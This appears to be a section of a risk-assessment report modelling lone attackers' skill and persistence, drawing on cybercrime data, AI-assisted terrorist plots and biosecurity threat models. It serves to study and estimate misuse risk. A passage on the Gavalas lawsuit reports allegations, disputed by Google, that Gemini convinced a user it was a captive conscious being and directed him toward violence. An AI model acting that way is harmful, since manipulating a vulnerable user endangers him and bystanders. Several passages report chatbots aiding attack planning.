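In *Pathways into Cyber Crime* (2017), Britain's National Crime Agency reported that suspects in its 2015 cybercrime investigations were 17 on average, compared with 37 in drugs cases and 39 in economic crime cases. Few 17-year-olds have had professional training, so these suspects had presumably taught themselves or used tools others had made. The average probably understates the age of cybercriminals as a whole, because police are more likely to catch the young and careless.

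Cybercrime suspects are also rare in official records. *Cyber-Offending and Traditional Offending over the Life-Course* (Weulen Kranenbarg, Ruiter and colleagues, 2018) used Dutch data on adult suspects from 2000 to 2012 and found 870 people suspected of cybercrime and 1.14 million suspected of other offences.

Records of reoffending are hard to interpret because police arrest so few offenders. Suppose police catch 5 percent of active offenders each year. A convicted offender who returns to crime for three years has a 14 percent chance of being arrested again. A three-year rearrest rate of 14 percent would therefore be consistent with every convicted offender returning to crime.

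Court cases are more useful as evidence of what one persistent person can do. Murray and colleagues cite two men who pleaded guilty in the United States to working with LockBit, a ransomware group that locks victims' files until they pay. Each man had carried out at least 12 successful attacks, one over three years and the other over two. The paper also cites the theft of patient records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, as an example of what one to three people can do. A Finnish court convicted a man of the theft in 2024. He already had a conviction for more than 50,000 computer break-ins as a teenager. These cases show that very persistent offenders exist, but not how common they are.

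### Skill for hire

A cybercriminal can buy much of the skill he lacks. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Cambridge researchers Collier, Clayton and colleagues note that people no longer need to build their own networks of hijacked computers or send their own spam, because they can pay specialists to do it, some of whom charge very little. The researchers conclude that, because of this market, some kinds of crime now require almost no skill.

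Skill depends partly on tools, so an attacker can raise his by buying a service, without learning anything. In the abstract ten-step project, a novice with a 50 percent chance at each step has about a 0.1 percent chance of finishing. If he can buy a service that raises eight of the steps to 95 percent, his chance rises to about 17 percent, and most of his remaining risk of failure comes from the two steps he can't buy help with. To predict what an attacker can do, an assessor needs to know which steps he can buy help with as well as what he knows.

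Most of the work behind these services is routine. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2020) lists tasks such as keeping customers happy, avoiding the police, finding new hosts after a ban and enforcing the service's own rules. According to Collier and colleagues, administrators and support staff learn few advanced technical skills from this work. A few teach themselves more, but most burn out.

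This is a problem for the time-cost curve, because more time makes success more likely only if the attacker spends it on the steps that are holding him back. Someone who spends two years answering customers' questions has been persistent but may be no better at breaking into a network than when he began.

News coverage makes it harder to judge attackers' skill. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, observe that victims and others describe almost every cybercrime as sophisticated, including very ordinary ones. A company that has lost its customers' data looks less negligent if the attacker seems highly skilled. An assessor who uses press reports to assign attackers to skill tiers will therefore place many of them too high.

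Money and reputation can matter more than technical ability in this market. Cybersecurity experts consulted by Murray and colleagues argued that the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation is getting accepted, and LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. According to their discussion, the top eight sellers of access to hacked networks account for 80 percent of listings. If so, many unskilled buyers depend on a few skilled suppliers. AI models are now another source of skill, and Anthropic found that among people using AI for cyber operations, the share it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent within a year.

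### SaferAI's baseline counts

Murray and colleagues estimated that current AI raises expected harm in seven of their nine scenarios. To do this, they first needed the number of actors and attempts for each scenario in a world where AI gives attackers no real help. Three of the scenarios involve attackers in the lowest tiers, OC1 and OC2. An OC1 attacker is one amateur who spends several days and up to $1,000 on an operation. An OC2 attacker is a group of one to three people with about $10,000. Unlike the companies' thresholds, the OC1 definition includes a time limit.

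However, they set out a full baseline only for an OC3 scenario, in which gangs of about ten people with about $1 million attack small and medium-sized companies. They give no comparable derivation for amateurs. For the OC3 estimate, they start with *affiliates*, the individuals or gangs who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by a larger operator, and narrow this group down.

| Who remains | Share kept | Number left | Basis |
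|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliates of eight ransomware operators | – | 700 | LockBit had 193 at its peak; the rest is assumed |
| Gangs of about ten people | One-third | 200, after rounding | Assumed |
| Those that attack companies of the chosen size | 40% | 80 | Assumed, guided by data on victims |
| Those that both steal and lock data | 40% | 32 | A published statistic, among several that conflict |
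| Those that use one particular way in | 29% | About 10 | Survey of victims |

Murray and colleagues give a range of 1 to 40 around the final figure of ten. They get this range by varying the assumed shares while keeping the number of affiliates at 700. That number may be too low, because it covers the affiliates of only eight ransomware operators, out of the roughly 80 they estimate exist.

Ten is the number of gangs in one narrow scenario, so using it as the number of low-skill cybercriminals would be a serious mistake. Murray and colleagues assign 200 affiliates to the ten-person gangs and treat the other 500 as OC2 groups of one or two people. That 500 is the closest thing to a count of lone attackers, but it comes from subtraction and nobody counted the groups themselves. In the low and high cases, ten-person gangs make up 10 and 50 percent of affiliates, which would leave 630 and 350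 smaller groups, respectively.

For attempts, they settled on 200 per gang per year, with a range of 75 to 500, after trying three methods:

- **Working time.** They assumed that half of attacks fail after one day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and a quarter take ten days and may succeed. The average is 4.25 days, which they rounded up to five. Six people working on attacks could then manage six a week, but they halved this because gangs are not perfectly efficient. The result is about 150 a year.
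- **Past successes.** They estimated three to four successful attacks per person per year. If one attempt in ten succeeds, each person makes about 35 attempts, and a gang of ten makes 350.
- **Morale.** They assumed that a gang needs one paid ransom a month to stay motivated. If 10 percent of attacks succeed and 30 percent of those victims pay, it must make 400 attempts a year.

The estimate from past successes may be too high, because much of the evidence comes from dividing an operator's victims by its number of affiliates, and an affiliate may be one person or a whole gang. If the three to four successes belong to a gang of ten, the estimate falls from 350 attempts to 35. The two men convicted in the LockBit cases averaged four to six successes a year each, which supports the higher figure, but prosecutors may be more likely to pursue prolific offenders.

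The morale assumption also conflicts with the rest of the model. The final success rate is 6.4 percent, not 10 percent. At 200 attempts a year, a gang would collect about four ransoms, a third of what it supposedly needs to keep going. Either gangs persist with fewer ransoms than assumed, or they make more than 200 attempts a year.

Murray and colleagues also found a published figure of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. If about 3,000 people made those attempts, each made roughly 160,000 that year, compared with 20 in Murray and colleagues' own estimate. They suspected that such totals count every fraudulent email or automated scan. Combining the published total with the SaferAI success rate would overstate the harm by a factor of about 8,000.

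As a check, they scaled up their estimate of ransom income to all 3,000 people and got $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024. This gives some support to the total, but it doesn't test the distribution of effort, because the calculation assumes that everyone earns about the same, which the evidence on concentration contradicts.

The number of attempts may also change. In the comments on SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic argued that attacks would multiply if they became very profitable and that defenders would respond to heavy losses. The SaferAI team agreed and acknowledged that treating the model's terms as independent is a limitation. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and this advice is especially apt for estimates about lone attackers.

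### Do the results apply to people who want to kill?

Much of what keeps cybercriminals going is missing from a physical attack, most importantly the opportunity to retry many times. A gang with a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt has about a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent, so even an unskilled gang can succeed eventually. A lone terrorist usually gets only one attempt, so he needs to be competent before he begins.

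The difference is smaller during preparation, when someone working on a long technical project may be able to repeat a failed step in private, as a cybercriminal can. He may learn more slowly, though, because a hacker usually finds out at once whether he got in, while a person can do a step of another kind of project badly without realising it. For each step, an assessor should ask whether the person can tell that he has failed and whether trying again would expose him.

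Cybercriminals' dropout rate may also be a poor guide to lone attackers because of profit. A ransomware gang has income to pay its members and a reason to continue after each success, while a person planning a single attack receives nothing along the way. He could quit sooner as a result. But it could also be that his motivation never depended on rewards, in which case the rate would overstate how likely he is to quit.

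The defacements during the war in Ukraine are the closest thing here to a test of whether politically motivated attackers persist, since many of the attackers had a political target and no obvious payment. They lost interest within weeks. But defacing a website is easy and carries little personal risk, and several of the most active participants were established defacers who had added new targets. Their loss of interest is therefore weak evidence about how long someone would persist after deciding to kill and expecting to die or go to prison.

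An assessor also cannot assume that a violent attacker could buy skill as easily as a cybercriminal can. Suppliers of criminal software have repeat customers and often take a share of the proceeds. A person planning one mass killing offers them little future business and would bring far more police attention. The near-zero skill barrier in parts of cybercrime is therefore a poor estimate of the barrier to physical attacks, unless separate evidence shows that someone is selling the necessary help.

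Most political defacers do little and a few do a great deal, and the same is true of people who attack for other reasons. This general pattern is more likely to apply to violent attackers than the specific numbers are. It would be reasonable to use a similarly uneven distribution as one scenario in a model of violent attackers, but not to copy the 30 percent share of the top ten defacers or the 200 attempts a year.

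Cybercrime records are most relevant to someone who wants to kill people with a cyberattack, for example by disabling a hospital's systems. Such an attacker could buy the same services as other criminals and might be able to retry as easily. Attackers in the lowest skill tier may still not be capable enough. Murray and colleagues left out scenarios of amateurs attacking critical infrastructure because they judged that hobbyists generally could not do it without AI.

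## Lone attackers who have used AI to plan violence

Most of the attackers in the terrorism datasets acted before capable chatbots existed, so their cases cannot show what AI changes. Researchers have begun to collect cases in which the attacker used AI, and these leave little doubt that lone attackers use AI models to plan. It is much harder to establish whether the models made the attacks more likely to succeed, because that depends on what each attacker would have managed without them.

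### What the collections count

*“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, analyses twelve violent plots supported by chatbots. ICCT had identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. This count includes operational uses, such as preparing an attack, but not propaganda.

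Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit based in London, keeps a longer list. Its July press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), counts more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and "linked to" more than 70 deaths. Novinky.cz, a Czech news site, gave the same totals in November when it covered a British hearing that discussed the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. The article's headline, *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých*, translates as "AI helped plan attacks. More than 70 deaths confirmed". The list does not establish that any of these people would have lived if the attacker had not used AI, though the deaths themselves may well be confirmed.

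The third collection is a database of plots and attacks from 2025. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025), an article excerpted in Small Wars Journal, describes three uses of AI in these cases: learning about a subject, picturing how an attack would look, and refining plans in conversation.

| Collection | What counts as a case | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| ICCT | A violent plot supported by a chatbot; propaganda excluded | 12 |
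| Tech Against Terrorism | A public case in which AI was an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence | More than 30 |
| Broekaert and Webber | A plot or attack in 2025 with AI used in operational planning | No total in Small Wars Journal |

The collections probably overlap, so adding their counts together could count some cases twice. None of these rules sets a minimum amount of use, so someone who asked a chatbot one question about a target counts the same as someone who worked with it for months. Not all the cases involve lone actors. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT for research before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

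Looser rules about which attacks to count can change the death toll a great deal. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) covers a report by the monitoring group MEMRI, which includes the attacker who killed 14 people in New Orleans on New Year's Day 2025. He killed them by driving a truck into a crowd. Broekaert and Clarke note that he used smart glasses for reconnaissance, but a phone camera would have served him about as well. Including or excluding this attack would change a total of 70 deaths by a fifth.

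### Who the users were and what they did

Four cases with some public detail show how varied the users are.

| Case | User | Reported use of AI | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Serving US special forces soldier | Planning an explosion | Carried it out and killed himself |
| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | Boy of 16 | Drafting a manifesto and preparing | Stabbed three fellow students |
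| New York, June 2025 | One suspect | Help with making a device, by his own account | Threw it onto subway tracks; arrested |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Teenager | Possible planning of a school attack, according to police | Arrested first |

Wells (2025) describes the first three cases in *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* but doubts that at least two of them were terrorism. The fourth case comes from ICCT. The AI Incident Database lists another teenager, in Sarthe, France, who allegedly planned attacks on schools and government buildings with ChatGPT's help.

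Three of these five users were teenagers, but that doesn't mean AI draws in young attackers. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) reports that about a third of the 486 people arrested on suspicion of terrorism in the EU in 2025 were under 18. Young people also make up much of the growth in chatbot use, so many of the users in these collections would be young even if AI had no influence on who attacks.

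In these cases, it is hard to find any help from AI that the attacker could not have replaced. The soldier in Las Vegas had years of military training. The Finnish boy used a knife, which required almost no technical help. The claim about the New York device rests on the suspect's word. Wells reviewed the public cases in September 2025 and concluded that none appeared to show AI providing a capability that was otherwise hard to get.

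Wells gives no figure for how long any of the three attackers used AI. The clearest account of duration comes from a lawsuit about a man who apparently had no plan to hurt anyone when he began using AI. According to Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, Jonathan Gavalas of Florida was using Google's Gemini for shopping lists two months before he drove, armed, to a storage facility near Miami airport in September 2025. His father's lawsuit alleges that Gemini had persuaded him that it was conscious and being held captive, and had sent him to destroy a vehicle and any witnesses. No vehicle came, and he killed himself three days later. Google says Gemini told him it was an AI and repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. No court has ruled on the claims.

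If the allegations are true, the AI gave Gavalas a motive and kept him going for about eight weeks, without adding much to his skill. In the risk formula, this would raise both the number of people who start (N) and their persistence. A test that measures how well volunteers do a technical task would not capture either effect.

### Does more efficient planning count as uplift?

The fullest sceptical argument appeared in the journal CTC Sentinel in May 2026. Hadley (2026) summarises it in *Guardrails Under Test*, a reply in the same journal. On this view, AI makes terrorists more efficient rather than transforming what they do, many of the feared uses are still hypothetical, and terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible and simple. Hadley agrees with nearly all of this reasoning, although he runs Tech Against Terrorism, which compiled the list of more than 30 cases.

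The sceptics' case is strongest for research and reconnaissance. An attacker could already study a target from his laptop using official websites and commercial imagery, so a chatbot mostly saves him time. For chemical or biological weapons, the sceptics argue that an attacker would still need considerable skill and knowledge. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into such weapons but never showed a serious operational capability.

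*In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) analysed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found that security services there also saw the terrorist threat as persistent rather than fundamentally changed. But most of those reports came out in 2025, so they offer little evidence about people using 2026 models. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* also predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

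The newer cases weaken the claim that terrorists have been slow to adopt AI more than they weaken the claim about capability. Police have released few details about the Montreal case, and the French case is still an allegation, so neither can show that a chatbot supplied something the user could not have found elsewhere.

An assistant that makes an attacker more efficient but no more capable still provides uplift, because the time it saves can determine whether he finishes before giving up. Suppose a project takes a novice 150 hours and he will give up after 100. An assistant that cuts the work by 40 percent brings it down to 90 hours, so he finishes, even though it has told him nothing he could not have found himself. Saving time matters little for a stabbing, which takes hardly any preparation, but could matter a lot for a long technical project. The sceptics' evidence comes mainly from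 attacks that need little preparation.

Hadley adds that a chatbot's small effects over a long conversation could add up, so it is a mistake to search for one decisive piece of information. The chatbot may correct a misunderstanding, settle a doubt or give a lonely person the sense that someone takes his project seriously. A cumulative effect is plausible, since about a third of the lone attackers Schuurman and colleagues studied had help from other people with their preparations, and a chatbot might replace some of that help. However, Hadley does not measure the effect. He also points out that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, so the public cases lag behind current use.

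### Training and persistence in Boko Haram

The strongest evidence that AI has helped attackers do difficult things comes from organised groups. In July 2026, Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a study based on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram or a rival faction, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, both factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, operational security and post-mission reviews. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) presents Boko Haram as only the start.

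Both factions helped their members learn to use AI tools. Chow (2026) reports in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* that, according to former members, foreign operatives had trained them to use chatbots. The groups then set up their own AI teams, which The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* describes as staffed by trusted people from senior operational and technical roles, including engineers and weapons specialists. Such people can often tell when a chatbot's answer is wrong, which a novice working alone cannot.

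An organisation can also survive failures that would end a lone attacker's project. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that ISWAP used AI advice to teach fighters a dangerous riding manoeuvre. Eighteen died in training, but eight succeeded, so the group still gained trained riders. If those were all the trainees, a lone attacker with the same odds would have had about a 69 percent chance of dying, which would have ended the project.

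The riders in this episode had AI advice and still needed a great deal of trial and error. That qualifies a remark by one of the former fighters, quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026): "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy."

The interviews are good evidence that the factions used AI routinely and believed it helped, but weaker evidence of how much it helped. Ingram notes that the study relies on testimony and has no server logs or proof that the fighters became more lethal. The 27 interviewees belonged to two related factions and may have repeated the same stories. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the tools the factions used. The interviewees had left the factions before Juelich spoke to them in 2025 and 2026, so their accounts probably concern older models than today's. Juelich found that the groups' use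 of AI remained conventional, although some interviewees said that their group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons.

An assessor who used these interviews to estimate a lone novice's chance of success would wrongly assume that he has instructors, engineers and replacements. Hadley argues that AI narrows the gap between small and large organisations, but the Nigerian evidence cannot test this because the factions already had the specialists AI would have to replace.

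### Why the number of AI-assisted plots cannot give uplift

The number of AI-assisted plots can rise even if AI has no effect on attacks. Suppose that 100 people plot attacks every year and half of them succeed, whether or not they use AI. In the first year, 10 of the 100 use a chatbot while planning. A few years later, 80 do, because nearly everyone now uses one for everything. The number of AI-assisted plots has risen eightfold, and so has the number that succeed, but the total number of attacks has not changed. The count can also miss a real increase in danger. Once nearly all plotters use AI, it can hardly rise any further, even if better models are making each plotter more dangerous.

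In 2025, Wells predicted the first pattern. He expected AI to appear in more investigations because hundreds of millions of people were using AI tools, often in place of a search engine, even if terrorists' behavior did not change much. Few researchers would now treat a rise in the number of attackers who used a search engine as evidence that search engines cause attacks.

The total number of plots is also changing. *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (2026), by the American extremism research lab PERIL, tracks nihilistic violent extremism, in which people seek violence for its own sake or for status online. It recorded 24 plots and attacks in 2024, 36 in 2025 and 69 in 2026 up to mid-November. Even if the share of these people who used AI had stayed constant, the number of AI-assisted plots would have nearly doubled from 2025 to 2026. AI might have contributed to the rise, but the counts don't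 distinguish its effect from that of other causes, such as the online networks that encourage the violence.

The share of plots that reach an attack can also mislead, because it depends on where the plots take place. In PERIL's data, attackers carried out 38 of the 69 plots in 2026, or 55 percent, compared with 51 percent over the whole period since 2014. But the authorities stopped 60 percent of plots in the United States and only 41 percent elsewhere, and 53 of the 2026 plots were outside the United States. At those rates, about 38 of the 69 plots would be expected to go ahead, which matches the actual number. This check is rough because the rates include the 2026 cases, but it leaves no increase to attribute to AI.

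Comparing deaths is even less reliable. Tech Against Terrorism's cases average a little over two deaths each, while PERIL's 210 plots and attacks caused 228 deaths, or about one each. This difference does not show that AI doubles the death toll, because deadly attacks are more likely to enter a list of public AI cases. Investigators search an attacker's devices more thoroughly when many people have died, and journalists report what they find. The two collections also cover different kinds of violence.

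An assessor also cannot calculate the share of attackers who use AI by dividing ICCT's eleven plots by the 45 attacks that Europol's *EU TE-SAT 2026* (2026) records for 2025. ICCT's figure covers a larger area and a longer period, and includes only plots publicly known to have involved AI. The true share is probably much higher than the recorded one.

### What would show that AI made the difference

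To attribute a plot's success to AI, an assessor has to estimate how the same person would have done without it. Full chat logs are a natural starting point because they show what he asked and when, whether he tried again after a refusal or failure, and how many hours he spent. Terrorism records almost never include these details. Investigators already have logs connected with the Las Vegas explosion, according to ASIS International.

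Logs alone are not enough, because a correct answer may have changed nothing. For each step that AI appeared to help with, someone with relevant expertise would need to check four things:

- whether the attacker already knew the answer, judging by his training, earlier searches and notes
- whether the answer was correct
- whether he acted on it
- how long a person like him would have taken to find it with other tools

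If the attacker already knew the answer or never used it, the AI contributed nothing at that step. If he would have needed another three weeks to find it, the uplift is those three weeks plus the chance that he would have given up or been caught during them.

The next step is to compare AI-assisted plots with plots that did not involve AI but match them in country, period, type of attack and the person's previous training. The comparison should include failures as well as attacks. Older plots are a less reliable comparison group because policing and online extremism have changed since then. Recent plotters who avoided AI may also differ from those who used it; for example, they may be older or more careful about security. Logs of AI use can help the police, so AI users may be more likely to be caught, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

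Measuring whether AI raises the success rate of plots would take far more cases than anyone has. If half of plots succeed without AI, researchers would need about 170 plots with AI and 170 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 65 percent. With 30 in each group, roughly the size of the largest collection, they could reliably detect only a rise to about 83 percent. Planning time is a better measure for small samples, since every plot has a duration and a large reduction could be detected with fewer cases.

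AI companies could also help researchers study people who begin planning an attack and then stop, a group that terrorism records omit. A company can see when a user who asked about an attack drops the subject, although the user may have lost interest, changed his mind or moved to another model. Independent researchers with access to anonymised records of these conversations could begin to estimate how quickly people give up, but they would still have to separate real intent from fiction, curiosity and bravado.

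## Building the distribution from incomplete records

The terrorism and cybercrime records contain arrest dates, some training histories and counts of attacks, but an attacker model requires estimates of how many out of every thousand people who start have a given level of skill, and how many will spend a given amount of time on the attempt. To produce these estimates, an assessor corrects the records for the people they leave out, chooses one probability distribution for skill and another for persistence, decides how strongly the two are correlated, and asks experts about whatever the records don't cover.

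### Correcting for selection bias

Selection bias distorts the records in several directions at once, so an assessor can't fix it by scaling every estimate up or down.

People who give up unnoticed are probably the largest group missing from the records. Many of them stopped because they lost interest or found the work too hard, so leaving them out makes the typical person who starts look more persistent and skilled than they are. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, likewise suggests that potential lone attackers may put in less effort on the whole than the databases imply.

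Records also omit people who escape detection, which biases the estimates the other way. Someone who covers his tracks for years is likely to be more careful than average, and often more patient, so a sample of arrested plotters understates skill, particularly at staying hidden. Most cybercrime offenders escape detection. In terrorism, those who do are mainly people who prepare but never attack, because few attackers remain unidentified.

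An arrest also hides how long someone would have gone on. Suppose 100 people are working on a project at the start of a month, and 30 quit and 20 are arrested before it ends. The 20 arrests shouldn't be counted as quitting, because those people didn't choose to stop. The standard correction assumes that they were at risk of quitting for half the month on average, so it counts them as 10 people instead of 20. That means 30 out of 90 quit and 67 percent persisted. The correction works only if the arrested people would have quit at the same rate as everyone else, which is doubtful if the careless people who get arrested are also impatient.

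Long projects are more likely to be discovered than short ones, so police files can greatly overstate their share. Suppose the files contain 60 people who would have worked for a month and 40 who would have worked for a year, and that everyone faced a 3 percent chance of discovery each month. A one-month project then has a 3 percent chance of entering the files, and a one-year project has about a 31 percent chance. Dividing each count by its chance gives 2,000 short projects and about 130 long ones, so long projects make up 40 percent of the files but only 6 percent of all projects. If the people with long projects were also more careful, and faced a 1 percent chance each month, there would be about 350 long projects, or 15 percent of the total. An assessor rarely knows the monthly chance of discovery, so it is best to try several values.

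| Problem with the records | Estimated skill | Estimated persistence |
|---|---|---|
| People who gave up unnoticed are missing | Too high | Too high |
| People who escaped detection are missing | Too low | Probably too low |
| Careless people appear too often | Too low | Too low if they are also impatient |
| Arrests end some projects early | Little effect | Too low |
| Long projects are easier to discover | Unclear | Too high |

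The number of people who start an attempt also needs correcting. Righetti counts about eight public incidents involving the toxin ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. Some specialists Righetti interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it, over thirty times the public figure. American state and local police have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes they stop, and they may choose not to publicise them. However, the specialists' figure is an impression, and it measures intentions rather than incidents.

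Even a complete record of past attacks could mislead, because attacks with a given motive become more and less common over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen during the 2010s. An average over several decades would have been too low for those years and too high for others.

### Choosing a form for skill

Few records show how well anyone did the technical work, so even a corrected dataset contains little direct information about skill. Researchers use a simple mathematical form instead. In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Nelson ask whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. Their model is a chain of steps from intent to a biological event, and an actor must complete every one.

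The model assumes that actors' power follows a *power law*, in which the number of actors falls by a constant factor each time power doubles. If the factor is four, for every 10,000 actors at one level there are 2,500 with twice the power and 625 with four times. The chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty. The model treats the steps as independent. Multiplying an actor's chance of completing the whole chain by the number of actors with the same power gives the expected number of successes at that level.

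As an example, suppose there are only two kinds of actor, with 100 weak actors for every strong one. A weak actor has a 0.5 chance of passing each step, and a strong actor has a 0.9 chance.

| Steps | Expected successes, 100 weak actors | Expected successes, 1 strong actor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Weak actors cause most of the successes when an attack takes five steps, but strong actors cause most of them when it takes ten. Each extra step multiplies the strong actor's chance of success relative to the weak actor's by 1.8 (0.9 divided by 0.5), which outweighs the hundredfold difference in numbers by the eighth step. Sandberg and Nelson similarly find that, in general, the perpetrator of an event would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. They also find that weak actors quickly overtake powerful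 ones as the number of steps falls.

The answer depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. If the weak actors' chance at each step were 0.6 instead of 0.5, they would cause 0.60 successes in the ten-step case, more than the strong actor's 0.35. The number of steps is also partly the analyst's choice. An analyst who splits a step with a 0.5 chance into two must give each half a chance of about 0.71 to keep the overall chance the same. Keeping 0.5 for both would make weak actors look less dangerous only because the analyst divided the same task into more steps.

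"Power" covers money, staff and equipment as well as skill. A lone person can't have the power of a government, so an assessor who wants a distribution for lone actors should cut the power law off at the most capable individual. The assessor has to use judgement to place the cut-off, since only a handful of known cases lie near it.

Real steps also differ in difficulty, and Sandberg and Nelson found that the hardest step then limits actors most. Montague's argument in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) rests on one such step, testing how a novel organism behaves outside the laboratory, which he considers tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than the steps before it. The outcome depends mostly on the environment, so he thinks even a very capable AI could not calculate it, and every change to the design would require more tests. He concludes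 that only a well-resourced group could carry out this testing, which rules out lone actors.

A very hard step matters far more than the number of steps. In the five-step case, the 100 weak actors together caused about five times as many successes as the strong actor. If one of those steps is replaced with one that weak actors pass one time in 10,000 and strong actors one time in ten, the weak actors cause about 0.0006 successes and the strong actor about 0.07, roughly a hundred times as many.

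Montague presents his argument as a correction and says Sandberg and Nelson argued that weak actors, as a class, make up most of the danger. They did not quite conclude that, and he acknowledges that they had warned about a single very hard step. His real disagreement with other researchers is about how hard that step is, a factual question on which he offers reasoning but no measurements. Righetti estimates a loosely comparable step, the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic, at about 20 percent, with a range of 10 to 40 percent. This estimate concerns known agents, which Montague leaves out of his model because he thinks defenders would be better prepared for them. Applying Montague's figure to every scenario would put the risk from lone actors near zero, while applying Righetti's would not, so this step deserves more research time than the rest of the chain.

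An analyst who models an attack as a chain of steps also assumes that the attacker will follow those steps. The US National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* concludes that probabilistic event trees, which are branching versions of such chains, are not enough on their own to model terrorism. An attacker who finds one step too hard may look for a way around it or choose an easier kind of attack, as many lone attackers in the terrorism records seem to have done.

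### Modeling persistence

A common choice for persistence is the *lognormal distribution*, in which the logarithm of the time invested follows a bell curve. It suits a population where most people stop early and a few continue for a very long time. Its two parameters are the median and the *log-spread*, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the time.

Suppose 1,000 people start an unspecified harmful project and work on it for a median of 10 days. With a log-spread of 1.0, about two-thirds of them work for between 4 and 27 days. With a log-spread of 1.5, about two-thirds work for between 2 and 45 days. The two populations differ more in their tails than these ranges suggest.

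| Time invested | People, log-spread 1.5 | People, log-spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 days | 500 | 500 |
| At least 30 days | 232 | 136 |
| At least 90 days | 71 | 14 |
| At least 180 days | 27 | 2 |
| At least a year | 8 | 0.2 |

If the project takes an unaided novice six months, one population contains about 27 people who might finish and the other contains about two. Knowing the exact median would not help an assessor choose between them.

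Ordinary records would barely help either, because an assessor doesn't know what share of persistent people they include. Suppose the police learn of 15 of the 1,000 starters, and investigators somehow establish how long each would have continued.

| Time invested | People in the records | Share discovered, if log-spread is 1.5 | Share discovered, if log-spread is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 days | 5 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
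| 30 to 90 days | 6 | 4% | 5% |
| 90 to 180 days | 3 | 7% | 25% |
| Over 180 days | 1 | 4% | 52% |

The same 15 records fit both populations. They include one person who lasted more than 180 days. That person could be one of about 27 if police find only 4 percent of such people, which is plausible because people who last that long tend to be careful. There could also be only about two such people if police find half of them, which is plausible because a long project gives others more chances to notice.

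Collecting more cases of the same kind would not solve this, because even if police files grew to 1,500 people in the same proportions, the assessor would still not know how many others the police had missed. A small random sample would be far more useful. With accurate durations for even 50 random starters, including those who quit within days, an assessor could usually tell a log-spread of 1.5 from one of 1.0. Nobody has such a sample, although anonymised records of how people use AI models might eventually provide something close to one. A sample of 50 would still contain only one or two people who lasted 180 days, so the estimate of the tail would depend on assuming that a lognormal curve holds that far out.

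Righetti approached the same problem by comparing several rough sources. One was a set of past bombing and biological plots. Rose Hadshar estimated how many months each had taken, based on public reporting. Another was a survey of 46 subject experts and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records. Righetti settled on the rule that, among people who have already put in one month, half of those remaining drop out each time the total time spent doubles.

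| Total time invested | Past plots | Survey median | Righetti's estimate and range | Lognormal, log-spread 1.5 | Lognormal, log-spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46–58% | 35% | 32% (20–60%) | 31% | 10% |
| 6 months | 37–64% | 15% | 16% (7–40%) | 12% | 1% |
| 12 months | 5–45% | 5% | 8% (2–30%) | 4% | 0.1% |
| 24 months | 5–25% | 1% | 4% (1–20%) | 1% | Under 0.1% |

All of these percentages are shares of the people who reach one month. The past plots give the highest figures, as expected if people who quit early are missing from them. The wider lognormal comes very close to the survey medians. That is partly luck, since the example's parameters are invented, but it suggests that a log-spread of 1.5 is a more sensible starting point than 1.0. The survey measures opinions, though, so the match can't confirm that real attackers behave this way.

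Righetti's halving rule is a power law with a heavier tail than either lognormal. It almost agrees with the wider lognormal at three months but gives about four times as many people at two years. An assessor with good data on only the first three months could therefore still be wrong about the second year by a factor of about four. This matters because successes come disproportionately from the tail. The survey medians imply that, among science graduates without specialist training, those who invest at least a year account for 63 percent of expected laboratory successes.

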